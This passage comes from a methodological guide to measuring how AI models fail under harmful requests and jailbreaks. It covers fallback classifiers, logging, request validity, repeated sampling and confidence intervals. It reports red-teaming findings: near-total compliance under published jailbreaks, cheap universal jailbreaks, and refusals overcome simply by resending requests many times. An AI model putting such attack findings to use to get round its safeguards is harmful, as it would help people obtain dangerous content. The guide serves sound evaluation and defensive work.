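Each rate is correct for its configuration. The 8% fairly describes what people can get out of the app, but it misrepresents Fable 5, which produced none of the failures. Neither rate shows how Fable 5 would have handled the 80 requests it never answered.

Anthropic's own cybersecurity results differ in the same way. A chart in the launch announcement shows Fable 5 making no progress on a set of hacking tasks, with a note that the company had set it to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. In the system card, Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, because Opus 4.8 ends up doing them.

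Real attacks on Fable 5.1, which followed in September, produced a similar pattern. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. In one attack test on coding tasks, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With a stronger attacker, 64% of the requests went to a weaker model, and all the successful attacks were among those requests. paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the product. Anthropic partly agrees, since it found that the fallback models answer some requests that the stronger model would have refused. But the classifiers send the requests that look most dangerous to the fallback models, so Fable 5.1 answered only the easier ones, and withstanding those doesn't prove that it would have withstood the rest.

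Testers can avoid most of this confusion by reporting the layers separately. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December with a new safety index, distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. Where a second model can step in, the results also need separate lines for its refusals and failures. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally with no safety classifiers. This matches the access a motivated attacker could get in each case, but the ranking therefore compares some models with their filters and others without.

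To report the layers, testers need to know which model produced each output. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, advise developers to record the model that answered, not the one they asked for. The API names it in every response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two further traps for testers who switch the fallback on:

- Once a conversation has fallen back, later messages can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, without the usual marker of a switch. In a jailbreak spread over several messages, the harmful output tends to come at the end, so it may well come from the other model.
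- If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the API returns a refusal. A tester who sends thousands of prompts at once may record refusals that a slower test would not have met.

### The same name for a different system

The safeguards around Fable 5 changed at least three times in its first two months, while its API name stayed "claude-fable-5". The hidden safeguard became visible in June. On 1 July the model returned with a new cybersecurity classifier, after a suspension that followed a dispute over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes changes in August that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's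 testing. On some biology questions, a tester would therefore have graded answers from Opus 4.8 in June and from Fable 5 in September.

Users noticed the July change, but many wrongly concluded that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group took a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

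Some developers offer dated versions of a model through the API. OpenAI's "gpt-5-2025-08-07", for example, always refers to the same version, while the company can point plain "gpt-5" at a newer one. Testers should use the dated name where there is one, although it fixes only the model version, not the filters around it. Anthropic warns in its system card that it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models, and describes its Fable 5 safety results as a snapshot from early June. Testers should therefore record the date of the test next to the version.

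With open-weight models, testers also can't be sure that the host is running the weights the developer released. A host can save money by compressing them, for instance by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. It can also retrain the model or add a hidden watermark to its text, and it may not tell customers. Sometimes the developer chose the compressed format. Together served the K3 weights in a 4-bit format that was Moonshot's official one.

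*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how to check this from outside. The tester collects several outputs for the same prompts from both the host and a trusted copy of the weights. A statistical test then measures how much the two sets of outputs differ and whether chance alone could explain the difference. In the summer of 2024, the researchers found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs that didn't match Meta's weights. Those services and models are now old, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is today. A mismatch means that a result from that host may not apply to the original model, but it doesn't mean that the altered model is less safe.

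The method needs a trusted copy, so it can't show whether a closed model is what its developer claims. For any model, a tester can take the simpler precaution of sending the same few prompts at the start and end of the test. If the answers or refusals shift sharply, something may have changed in between.

### What to log, and how to word the claim

Nobody can reconstruct these details a month later, so testers should save them for every request while the test is running:

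- **Route:** the app, the developer's API or a third-party host, and the company that actually ran the model. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter pass requests on to other companies. In its comparison of open-weight models with Claude, the cloud company Ubicloud lists both the service it called and the provider behind it.
- **Model:** the exact name requested, the name that came back with the output, and for open weights the release and number format.
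- **Time:** the date and hour, with the time zone.
- **Instructions:** the full system prompt, or a note that there was none.
- **Settings:** temperature, reasoning effort and output limit, including any left at their defaults.
- **Safeguards:** whether a filter or fallback was active, as far as the tester can know, and any reason code for a block.
- **Surroundings:** tools, memory and the type of account, because some developers lift safeguards for vetted customers.

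The most important settings can go in the name of the tested model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels its results "Max, Default Fallback", so anyone who copies the score can also copy the reasoning effort and fallback mode.

A tester who used only the API should say so in the same sentence as the result and leave the app out of the headline. For example: "Through the API, with no system prompt and default settings, the model answered 12 of 50 harmful requests on 5 October. We did not test the app." The tester should not add that the app is probably better protected, because Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child safety in the app than through the API.

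A tester who wants to write about the app can resend the 12 successful prompts through it on the same day. If 5 of them work, the tester can report that 5 of the 12 also worked in the app. The tester can't report that 5 of all 50 prompts work in the app, because some of the 38 that failed through the API might have worked there.

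## Choose requests that would be harmful if answered

After settling on a configuration, the tester needs a list of harmful requests. The failure rate means little unless answering them would break some reasonable rule. Researchers call this requirement content validity, which means that the items in a test match what the test claims to measure. For example, a check on whether shops sell age-restricted goods to minors would lack content validity if the teenager asked for lemonade.

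### Harmful requests that weren't

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks on eight models. The comparison used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation, based on the usage policies of companies such as Google and OpenAI. Without a jailbreak, the models failed on between 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) of the requests. In some categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

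Those models are old, and weak safeguards are only part of the explanation. Two of the adult-content requests are harmless to answer. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and the other asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

Chu and colleagues also reported that jailbreaks got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to engage in political activities more than 80% of the time, although OpenAI prohibited them. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against the policy that was probably in force at the time, which banned campaigning and lobbying. They judged that one request would clearly break the policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A stricter reader could count several of the borderline requests as violations, because the policy also banned "facilitating" campaigning and lobbying.

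Most of the ten requests begin with "Can you" or "Could you", so they are worded as questions about the model's abilities, not as instructions to do something. One is about campaign materials for various demographic groups and doesn't mention politics. Llama 3 replied that it could help, apparently with a marketing campaign, and asked for details. It refused the one request that was a clear violation.

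Including harmless requests also gives better scores to models that refuse too much. Suppose 15 of 50 requests are harmless, and two models each fail on 5 of the other 35. Model A rightly answers the harmless requests, but the test counts those answers as failures, so its failure rate is 40%. Model B refuses them and gets 10%. On the 35 harmful requests, both models fail 14% of the time.

Testers can prevent most of this before they send anything. For each request, they should write down the rule a full answer would break and briefly describe what that answer would contain. If they can't, they should drop the request. They should also turn "Can you" questions into instructions, and ask a colleague to sort the requests into clear, borderline and harmless without seeing any outputs. If a rule comes from the developer's policy, they need a dated copy, because policies can change, as OpenAI's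 has several times. They should also report whose rule it is, because a model can break a company's ban on campaigning without endangering anyone.

### Send the same requests without the jailbreak

Anyone who tests a jailbreak should also send the base prompts as they are. Two tests by FAR.AI show why.

In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* reported results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request through DeepSeek's official API. Under three attacks, it complied with 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model, which still worked unchanged and took the attacker about 15 minutes. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reported that the model complied with 0.3% of plain requests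 and up to 99.4% under attack.

The results with and without the attacks together show that the models normally refused these requests and that the attacks changed this. With only the plain requests, both models would look almost perfectly safe. A reader who saw only the attack results couldn't tell whether the jailbreak had made any difference, since some models answered half of Chu and colleagues' list without one.

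The Kimi figures aren't strictly comparable, because "up to" marks the attacker's best result and the 0.3% is an overall rate, but the gap is far too large for this to matter. The DeepSeek post doesn't include the number of requests. Two of its attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time, which requires at least 223 outputs if that figure is a simple proportion.

A fair test of a jailbreak tries the plain requests as many times as the jailbroken ones. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat the same 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, with about 50 tries and a different judge. Most of that jailbreak's apparent success may therefore have come from repetition.

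A refusal doesn't prove that the request was harmful, though, because some models refuse harmless requests too.

### Add harmless look-alikes

A harmless look-alike is a request that shares its vocabulary or subject with a harmful one but is fine to answer. Examples in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) include shooting in a competitive game, morphine in academic chemistry and a venture-capital firm that wants to liquidate assets. The paper also pairs requests on the same subject, where the harmless one asks the model to explain an event or institution and the harmful one asks it to argue for something.

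Testers don't have to write their own requests. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest, a public set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists two sets of matched pairs, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, and OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless requests.

With look-alikes, a tester can measure how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests. In Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3, the refusal rates for unsafe and harmless requests differed by 28 percentage points on Moonshot's filtered service and by 82.5 on Together's servers. The audit's appendix lists different figures for the same test, so these gaps may not be exact.

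A tester who only wants to show that a jailbreak works can skip this control, but anyone ranking models needs it because, without it, a model that refused everything would come first.

### Run another model through the same test

In 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. Without the American figure, the 94% could mean that the technique worked on every model. Cisco's 2025 test came close to that outcome, with rates of 100% for R1 and 96% for Llama.

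A model can look more or less safe depending on which models it is compared with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but that it may be more robust to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. A journalist who reported only one of these findings could write an accurate but one-sided article.

Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that this shows whether a model has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with rivals. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58. FAR.AI found none for Claude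 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. This gap could exist even if all four models were safer than their predecessors. For a company deciding whether to upgrade, though, an older model is the better comparison.

Testing a second model also checks the test itself. Agarwal ran K3 and three other models through StrongREJECT, a fixed set of harmful prompts on which a lower score means a more robust model. K3 scored 0.048 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.032. Both scores look excellent, but FAR.AI had broken DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost every time three months earlier. The most likely explanation is that the prompts contained no strong attack. If so, K3's score is weak evidence of how well it would resist one.

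### One message or a conversation

Testers can send each request in a single message (a single-turn test) or let the attacker read the reply and try again (a multi-turn test). The choice can change which model looks safest, as Conley and Chang found in Cisco's May 2026 study of closed models.

They tested five models from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, three from Amazon and one from Google. They also tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off, and counted these as two models, for a total of 15. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, about 97 conversations per model. Failure rates ranged from 2% to 65% on single prompts and from 8% to 88% in conversations. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 points. Five of these failed more often in conversations, and three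 failed less often.

| Model | Single-turn failure rate | Multi-turn failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 65% | 31% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 64% | 29% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 3% | 25% |
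| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2% | 11% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning had equal scores on single prompts, but their scores differed by 80 points in conversations. Nova 2 Lite ranked fourth-worst of the 15 models on one test and best on the other. Cisco concludes that a single-turn rate does not reliably predict what happens when an attacker can adapt, and these figures support that conclusion.

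These results don't show that the extra messages caused the whole change. An attacker with several turns can open with the same message as an attacker with one, so more turns should rarely make an attack less successful. Yet the rates for all three Nova models fell sharply, so the two tests probably differed in more than length. Conley and Chang don't state that both tests used the same base prompts. They also count successes per attack, and an average conversation contains nearly five attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher than the table suggests.

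The single-turn rates are not a control for plain requests either, because many of the prompts already contained a jailbreak. A cleaner design would send the same base prompts plainly, then in a single-message jailbreak, and then in a conversation.

It is also unclear whether the prompts asked for harmful content. Single-turn failure rates were highest for hate speech (28%), profanity (26%) and "specialized advice" (23%). Few people would consider a swear word as harmful as a weapon recipe, and specialized advice might include ordinary medical or legal questions, which readers can't check without seeing the prompts.

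Conley and Chang warn that they deliberately included difficult prompts, so the rates don't estimate how often models fail in real use. The differences between topics are hard to interpret for the same reason. In conversations, the models failed on 61% of attacks about murder and 4% of those about bomb threats, but the murder attacks may have been better designed. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this problem to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in another.

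### Public and private request sets

Anyone can use a public set such as HarmBench to repeat a test and compare models on the same requests. Readers can also spot bad items. Anybody could go through Chu and colleagues' 160 requests one by one only because the team had released them.

Developers may have trained the model on a public set, even if only by collecting text from the web. The model might then refuse the requests as worded in the set but answer them when they are rephrased.

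Outsiders can rarely measure how much this matters. The closest evidence is about ability rather than safety. NIST reports that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as two-month-old American models in DeepSeek's own evaluations, but similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old, in CAISI's evaluations, which include private tests. Training on public test questions could cause such a gap, but so could DeepSeek's choice of which tests to report.

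A private set avoids the problem at first, but the developer receives a copy once someone sends it through the API. Because readers can't see the requests, they have to trust that the requests were harmful and that the tester didn't keep only the ones that made a model look bad. Safety is rarely a good reason to hide base prompts, which are usually much less dangerous than the attack prompts built on them.

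A tester with limited time can use half public requests and half new ones on the same topics. If the model refuses the public half much more often, those requests may have been in its training data, or the new ones may be harder to recognize as harmful. If a rival model refuses both halves equally often, the second explanation is less likely.

### What an afternoon's list can represent

If a tester thinks up thirty requests in an afternoon, the results apply only to those thirty. The tester can soundly report that "the model answered 9 of the 30 requests we wrote", but not that "the model complies with 30% of harmful requests", because the tester didn't draw the thirty from all harmful requests and nobody has a list of those. Such a percentage would have a clear meaning if the tester drew the requests from the harmful ones that real users send to the product, as Chouldechova and colleagues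 suggest, but only the developer has those logs.

The mix of topics can affect the failure rate more than the choice of model does. Suppose a model fails on 60% of requests for profanity and 5% of requests about weapons. A list with 40 profanity requests and 10 weapons requests gives an expected failure rate of 49%, and the reverse mix gives 16%. Testers should therefore publish the number of requests and the result for each topic.

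A short list of requests can support a narrow claim. For example, a tester could list ten common kinds of phishing email that impersonate a bank, write three requests for each, and draw a cautious conclusion about how the model handles requests for such emails. A tester could also draw requests at random from a public set, as Cisco did in 2025. The result then describes that set, with a margin of error that depends on how many requests the tester drew.

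Testers should finalize the list of requests before they see any outputs. *Localizing Safety Alignment* kept only harmful requests that a safety-trained model refused and its base version answered. That suited its purpose of finding the parts of a model that produce refusals, but it guarantees a failure rate of zero on plain requests. A tester who tries 100 requests and publishes a test made of only the 30 that drew harmful answers inflates the failure rate through the same kind of selection.

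A tester can include all three controls in an afternoon. Testing the new model and one rival on 20 harmful requests, with and without the jailbreak, and on 20 look-alikes produces 120 outputs if each prompt is tried once. Any questions about dangerous biology should go last, because a tester who loses access halfway may have no controls to report. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's API key for prohibited biological use after he had run biology tests through it.

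## How many requests and how many repeats

A tester who can send 500 prompts could try 500 different requests once each, or 50 requests ten times each. Repeats matter because a model can refuse a request and then answer the identical request a minute later.

### Why the same request can get different answers

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, after a harmful request, the first token has a 98% chance of opening a refusal and a 2% chance of being "Sure". About one output in fifty will then begin with "Sure", and those outputs will tend to go on to comply.

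A lower temperature makes the likely tokens even more likely. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the output should never change. In practice, testing at temperature 0 only reduces the variation, although Cisco wrote that it "grants reproducibility".

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round the numbers they work with, so a long sum can come out slightly differently if the additions happen in another order. A server processes many customers' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Batch size varies with traffic, which a customer can neither see nor control. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there.

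The company asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the same harmless question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. The fix slowed the server from 26 to 42 seconds in a speed test on a smaller model. Testers who run open weights themselves can use it, but those who go through a provider's API have to accept whatever the provider runs.

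Even if temperature 0 removed all randomness, it could give the wrong failure rate. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 50 harmful requests at its normal setting, and that the first token decides whether it answers or refuses. At temperature 0 it would refuse all 50, and the tester would report a failure rate of 0% instead of 20%. Partly for this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Testers should normally use the same temperature that users get.

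### How often refusals flip

Changes in a response's wording matter to a safety test only if they turn a refusal into an answer. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this happens by sending 876 plain harmful requests from two public sets to four small open-weight models. Each model received each request 20 times, five at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 outputs as refusals, partial answers or full answers. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

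| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column overstates the problem. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of requests that flipped falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. The flips were also concentrated in requests where the harm is debatable. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By that measure, 89% of the copyright requests, 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Some of the flips came from the judge, not the model. For nine requests, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same output five times at temperature 0, but Claude labelled the copies differently.

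All four models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be either more or less stable. The study is good evidence that flips happen, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to a new frontier model.

Larsen concludes that trying each request once is unreliable, which is right if the aim is to classify individual requests. At temperature 1, a single try at Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of five tries only 90.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% at temperature 0. An average failure rate is less affected by this, because results flip in both directions and the errors partly cancel out. Larsen's data partly support this, since flips were most common at temperature 1 but the share of full answers was lowest there, at 3.0%. (Larsen suspects that the outputs were sometimes too incoherent to count as answers.) One try at each of many requests therefore gives a fair estimate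 of the failure rate on a single try, but doesn't show what an attacker could get by asking again.

### What repeated tries do to the score

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a particular request in one try. The model gets through that try safely with probability 1 − p, and through K independent tries with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

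1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model responds unsafely to a request 2% of the time, a single try will look safe 98 times out of 100. In 50 tries, the chance of at least one unsafe response is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

| Chance of failure per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

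The last column comes from the comparison in which a team gave its own attack 392 tries per request and a rival attack only one. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a request with even a 1% chance of failure is almost certain to fail at least once in 392 tries, so the team's attack could have scored higher without being any better. The rival attack built 500 versions of its prompt for each request and kept only the last. Testing 392 of those versions would have been a fairer comparison.

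The team's attack changed only the sampling settings, such as temperature, and the team concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by sending 100 requests 49 times under each setting. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the failure rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests on which the model failed at least once in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made failures less likely on many requests, but they raised the chance of failure on others from almost none to a small one, which is often enough to produce a failure in 49 tries.

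This is also why the formula doesn't work with an average failure rate. Suppose a model fails in 2% of its outputs across 50 requests. If every request fails 2% of the time, the expected best-of-50 rate is 64%. If one request always fails and the other 49 never do, the best-of-50 rate is 2%.

Repetition can work without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues got a success rate of 83% from Llama 2 7B Chat by repeating plain requests. That figure has little bearing on current products, because the model dates from 2023 and the temperature of 2.0 was far above normal, but repeated tries raise the chance of at least one success with any model whose outputs vary.

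Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated plain requests to the same model at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one try at each of 50 requests, the model failed on none. With 100 tries at each, it failed at least once on 100% of the requests according to a check for refusal phrases, 50% according to a stricter AI judge, and roughly 42% according to one researcher's informal reading. Some of the apparent failures were incoherent text that contained no refusal, and every extra try gives a judge another chance to make that mistake. Even so, the informal reading found far more failures across 100 tries than the single try had shown.

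The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on another old model, Vicuna. One keeps rewording the request, and the other wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewording attack scored 64% with up to 25 outputs per request, while the story attack scored 32% with one. When both could use up to five outputs, the rewording attack scored 16% and the story attack scored 66%. The rewording attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

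A quick test can create the same problem by accident. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of failing each time they are sent a request. If a tester gives the new model five tries per request and its rival one, and counts a request as failed if any try fails, the expected failure rates are 41% and 10%. Resending only the refused requests also raises the failure rate, because refusals can turn into failures but failures are not retested. Testers should fix the number of tries before they start and use it for every model.

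The formula assumes separate conversations and a constant p. At temperature 0 the tries are nearly identical, so running 50 may reveal little more than running one. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account gets banned after ten tries will do worse.

### How uncertain a score from 50 requests is

Cisco drew its 50 requests at random from HarmBench, and a different draw would have produced somewhat different scores. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If many testers repeated the procedure, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate for all of HarmBench.

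The usual calculation starts with the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate. For a score r from n requests, each tried the same way, it is

√( r(1 − r) / n )

For o1-preview's 26% this comes to 6.2 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an interval of 14% to 38%. The method breaks down near 0% and 100%. For R1's 50 failures out of 50 it gives a standard error of zero, as if no further request could possibly have gone differently. The Wilson interval avoids this. Its two ends, with z = 1.96, are

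( r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

| Model | Failures out of 50 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

R1's interval is far from those of Claude and o1-preview, so sampling error can't explain the gap. R1's interval overlaps with Llama's, and a difference of two requests is far too small to rank those two models.

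The test also cannot rank Claude and o1-preview. Their scores differ by 10 points with a standard error of about 9, so the 95% interval runs from 8 points in Claude's favour to 28 in o1-preview's. Capacity Media printed the scores side by side with no margin of error, and a reader would naturally take o1-preview to be the safer model. In the team's follow-up paper, o1-preview scored 56% and ranked behind Claude.

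That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of requests. If Cisco sent both models the same 50, as its post implies, a paired analysis would usually be more precise, because models tend to agree on which requests are easy to refuse. In an example from Miller, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third.

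A paired analysis needs the result for each request, and Cisco published only overall scores and a breakdown by category. But even the most favourable results would not have settled whether o1-preview or Claude ranked higher. If all 13 of o1-preview's failures were on requests where Claude also failed, the models would differ on five requests, always in o1-preview's favour. Five tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in 16, or about 6%, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

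Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, kept per-request results, so they could compare models request by request. Two small models refused 99% and roughly 92% of the same 100 disguised harmful requests. Their results differed on seven requests, and the same model refused each time. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all seven would go the same way one time in 64, so the difference between the models is probably real, though small.

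A perfect score is uncertain too. If a model refuses all 50 requests, its true failure rate could still be close to 6%, because a model with that rate would get through 50 random requests without a failure about one time in 20. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, a tester would need about 300 refusals in a row.

Conley and Chang's later study for Cisco used 2,006 single prompts per model, which kept the margins of error to at most 2.1 percentage points either way. Their breakdown of conversations by topic relies on far less data, with about five attacks per model on most topics. Three failures in five attacks would give an interval from 23% to 88% for the failure rate, and Conley and Chang warn against reading much into such small groups.

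These intervals account only for random sampling error. R1's 93–100% interval applies to requests like those in HarmBench, under Cisco's attack and settings. It doesn't account for a judge that marks harmless outputs as failures, a filter that changed halfway through the test, or a different mix of topics. If a tester made up the requests, there is no larger set for the interval to describe.

### Different requests or more repeats

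*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction noise", which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Repeating requests reduces only the prediction noise.

Miller gives the formula. With n requests and K tries at each, the standard error of the average failure rate is

√( (B + W/K) / n )

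where B is the variance between requests, meaning how much their true failure rates differ, and W is the average variance between tries at the same request. K divides only W, while n divides everything.

Suppose a model's average failure rate is 26% and B is 0.092, as it would be if the model answered a fifth of the requests about 87% of the time and the rest about 11% of the time. For a single try, B and W add up to 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.192, so W is 0.100.

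| Requests | Tries at each | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.2 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.3 points |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 points |

Trying each of the 50 requests ten times takes 500 prompts instead of 50 and reduces the standard error by only about a quarter. Even unlimited repeats would not reduce it below 4.3 points. Using the 500 prompts to try 500 different requests once each reduces the standard error to 2.0 points.

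A tester who sends 50 requests ten times each can calculate the failure rate for each request, then calculate the standard error from those 50 rates. Treating the outputs as 500 independent results would give a standard error of 2.0 points when the true figure is 4.5. Errors of this size aren't unusual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

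Requests that are very similar cause a milder form of the same problem. Thirty requests for phishing emails, three for each of ten types, may provide little more information than ten if the model treats all three of a type alike. Miller recommends calculating the standard error by group, which tripled the standard error on one reading test where many questions were about the same passage.

Conley and Chang's test may have this problem too. They calculated their margins of error from about 466 attacks per model, but those attacks took place in only about 97 conversations. For Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate of 11%, the margin is about 3 percentage points if every attack is independent and about 6 if all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together. The true margin is probably between the two.

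### When repeats are worth the money

Repeats are necessary when the claim is about persistence. A tester who wants to know what an attacker can get in 50 tries has to make 50 tries, because the answer can't be worked out from the average failure rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of requests on which the model has failed at least once against the number of tries. A log of 50 tries at each request also includes the data for any smaller number, so the tester can report the single-try failure rate from the same run.

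In 454 of Larsen's 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model answered in full at least once in 20 tries. Larsen estimates that for half of these 454, an attacker would need two tries or fewer on average. This figure is low partly because 20 tries would usually miss combinations in which the model answers in full only once in a hundred tries.

Repeats are also useful when the claim covers only a fixed list of requests. If a tester reports only how a model handles "the 50 requests we wrote", the choice of requests adds no uncertainty, and B drops out of the formula. In the example above, the standard error would then fall from 4.5 points with one try per request to 1.4 with ten.

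A tester who intends to publish a single striking failure should also repeat the prompt. Sending it another 20 times costs very little, and readers will draw different conclusions from 19 further failures than from none. The tester should report the original failure separately from the repeats, since it prompted them.

New requests can also take a lot of work, because somebody has to write each one and check that answering it would do harm. There may not be 500 distinct ones on a narrow subject. A tester with 50 good requests and money to spare will learn more from repeating them than from adding 450 poor ones.

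Testers rarely know B and W in advance, but they can estimate them roughly by trying each request twice. W is about half the share of requests on which the two tries disagree, so if one request in five gets one refusal and one answer, W is about 0.10. In the example, this design has a standard error of 2.4 points, slightly above the 2.0 from 500 single tries. It also shows how often the model changes its answer.

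## Grade the outputs and check the grader

A test with 500 requests produces at least 500 outputs. Most testers use a program to decide which of them are safety failures, and its mistakes directly affect the failure rate.

### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | How it works | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | A script searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts every other output as a failure | Flags empty, garbled and useless outputs; misses harmful answers that open with an apology |
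| Trained classifier | A model trained on human-labelled examples gives a verdict | Less reliable on writing styles and attacks that were rare in its training examples |
| Language model with a rubric | A general-purpose model receives the request, the output and written grading instructions | Verdicts shift with the wording of the instructions; small models can miss most of the harm |
| Human | A person reads the output | Slow; people disagree about borderline cases |

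A commercial language model is the easiest of these to set up, but it may refuse to grade harmful text, and its provider may suspend the tester's account. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that their accounts were often suspended for this reason. Testers can avoid both problems by running an open-weight judge on their own machine.

### How lenient judges inflate the score

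A judge that only looks for refusals will count all of these as failures:

- an empty output, or a string of nonsense
- a disclaimer followed by nothing useful
- cheerful agreement to help, with no information
- an invented answer, such as a recipe with made-up ingredients

This is like an inspector on a test purchase recording a sale whenever the shop assistant doesn't refuse, even if the teenager buys nothing.

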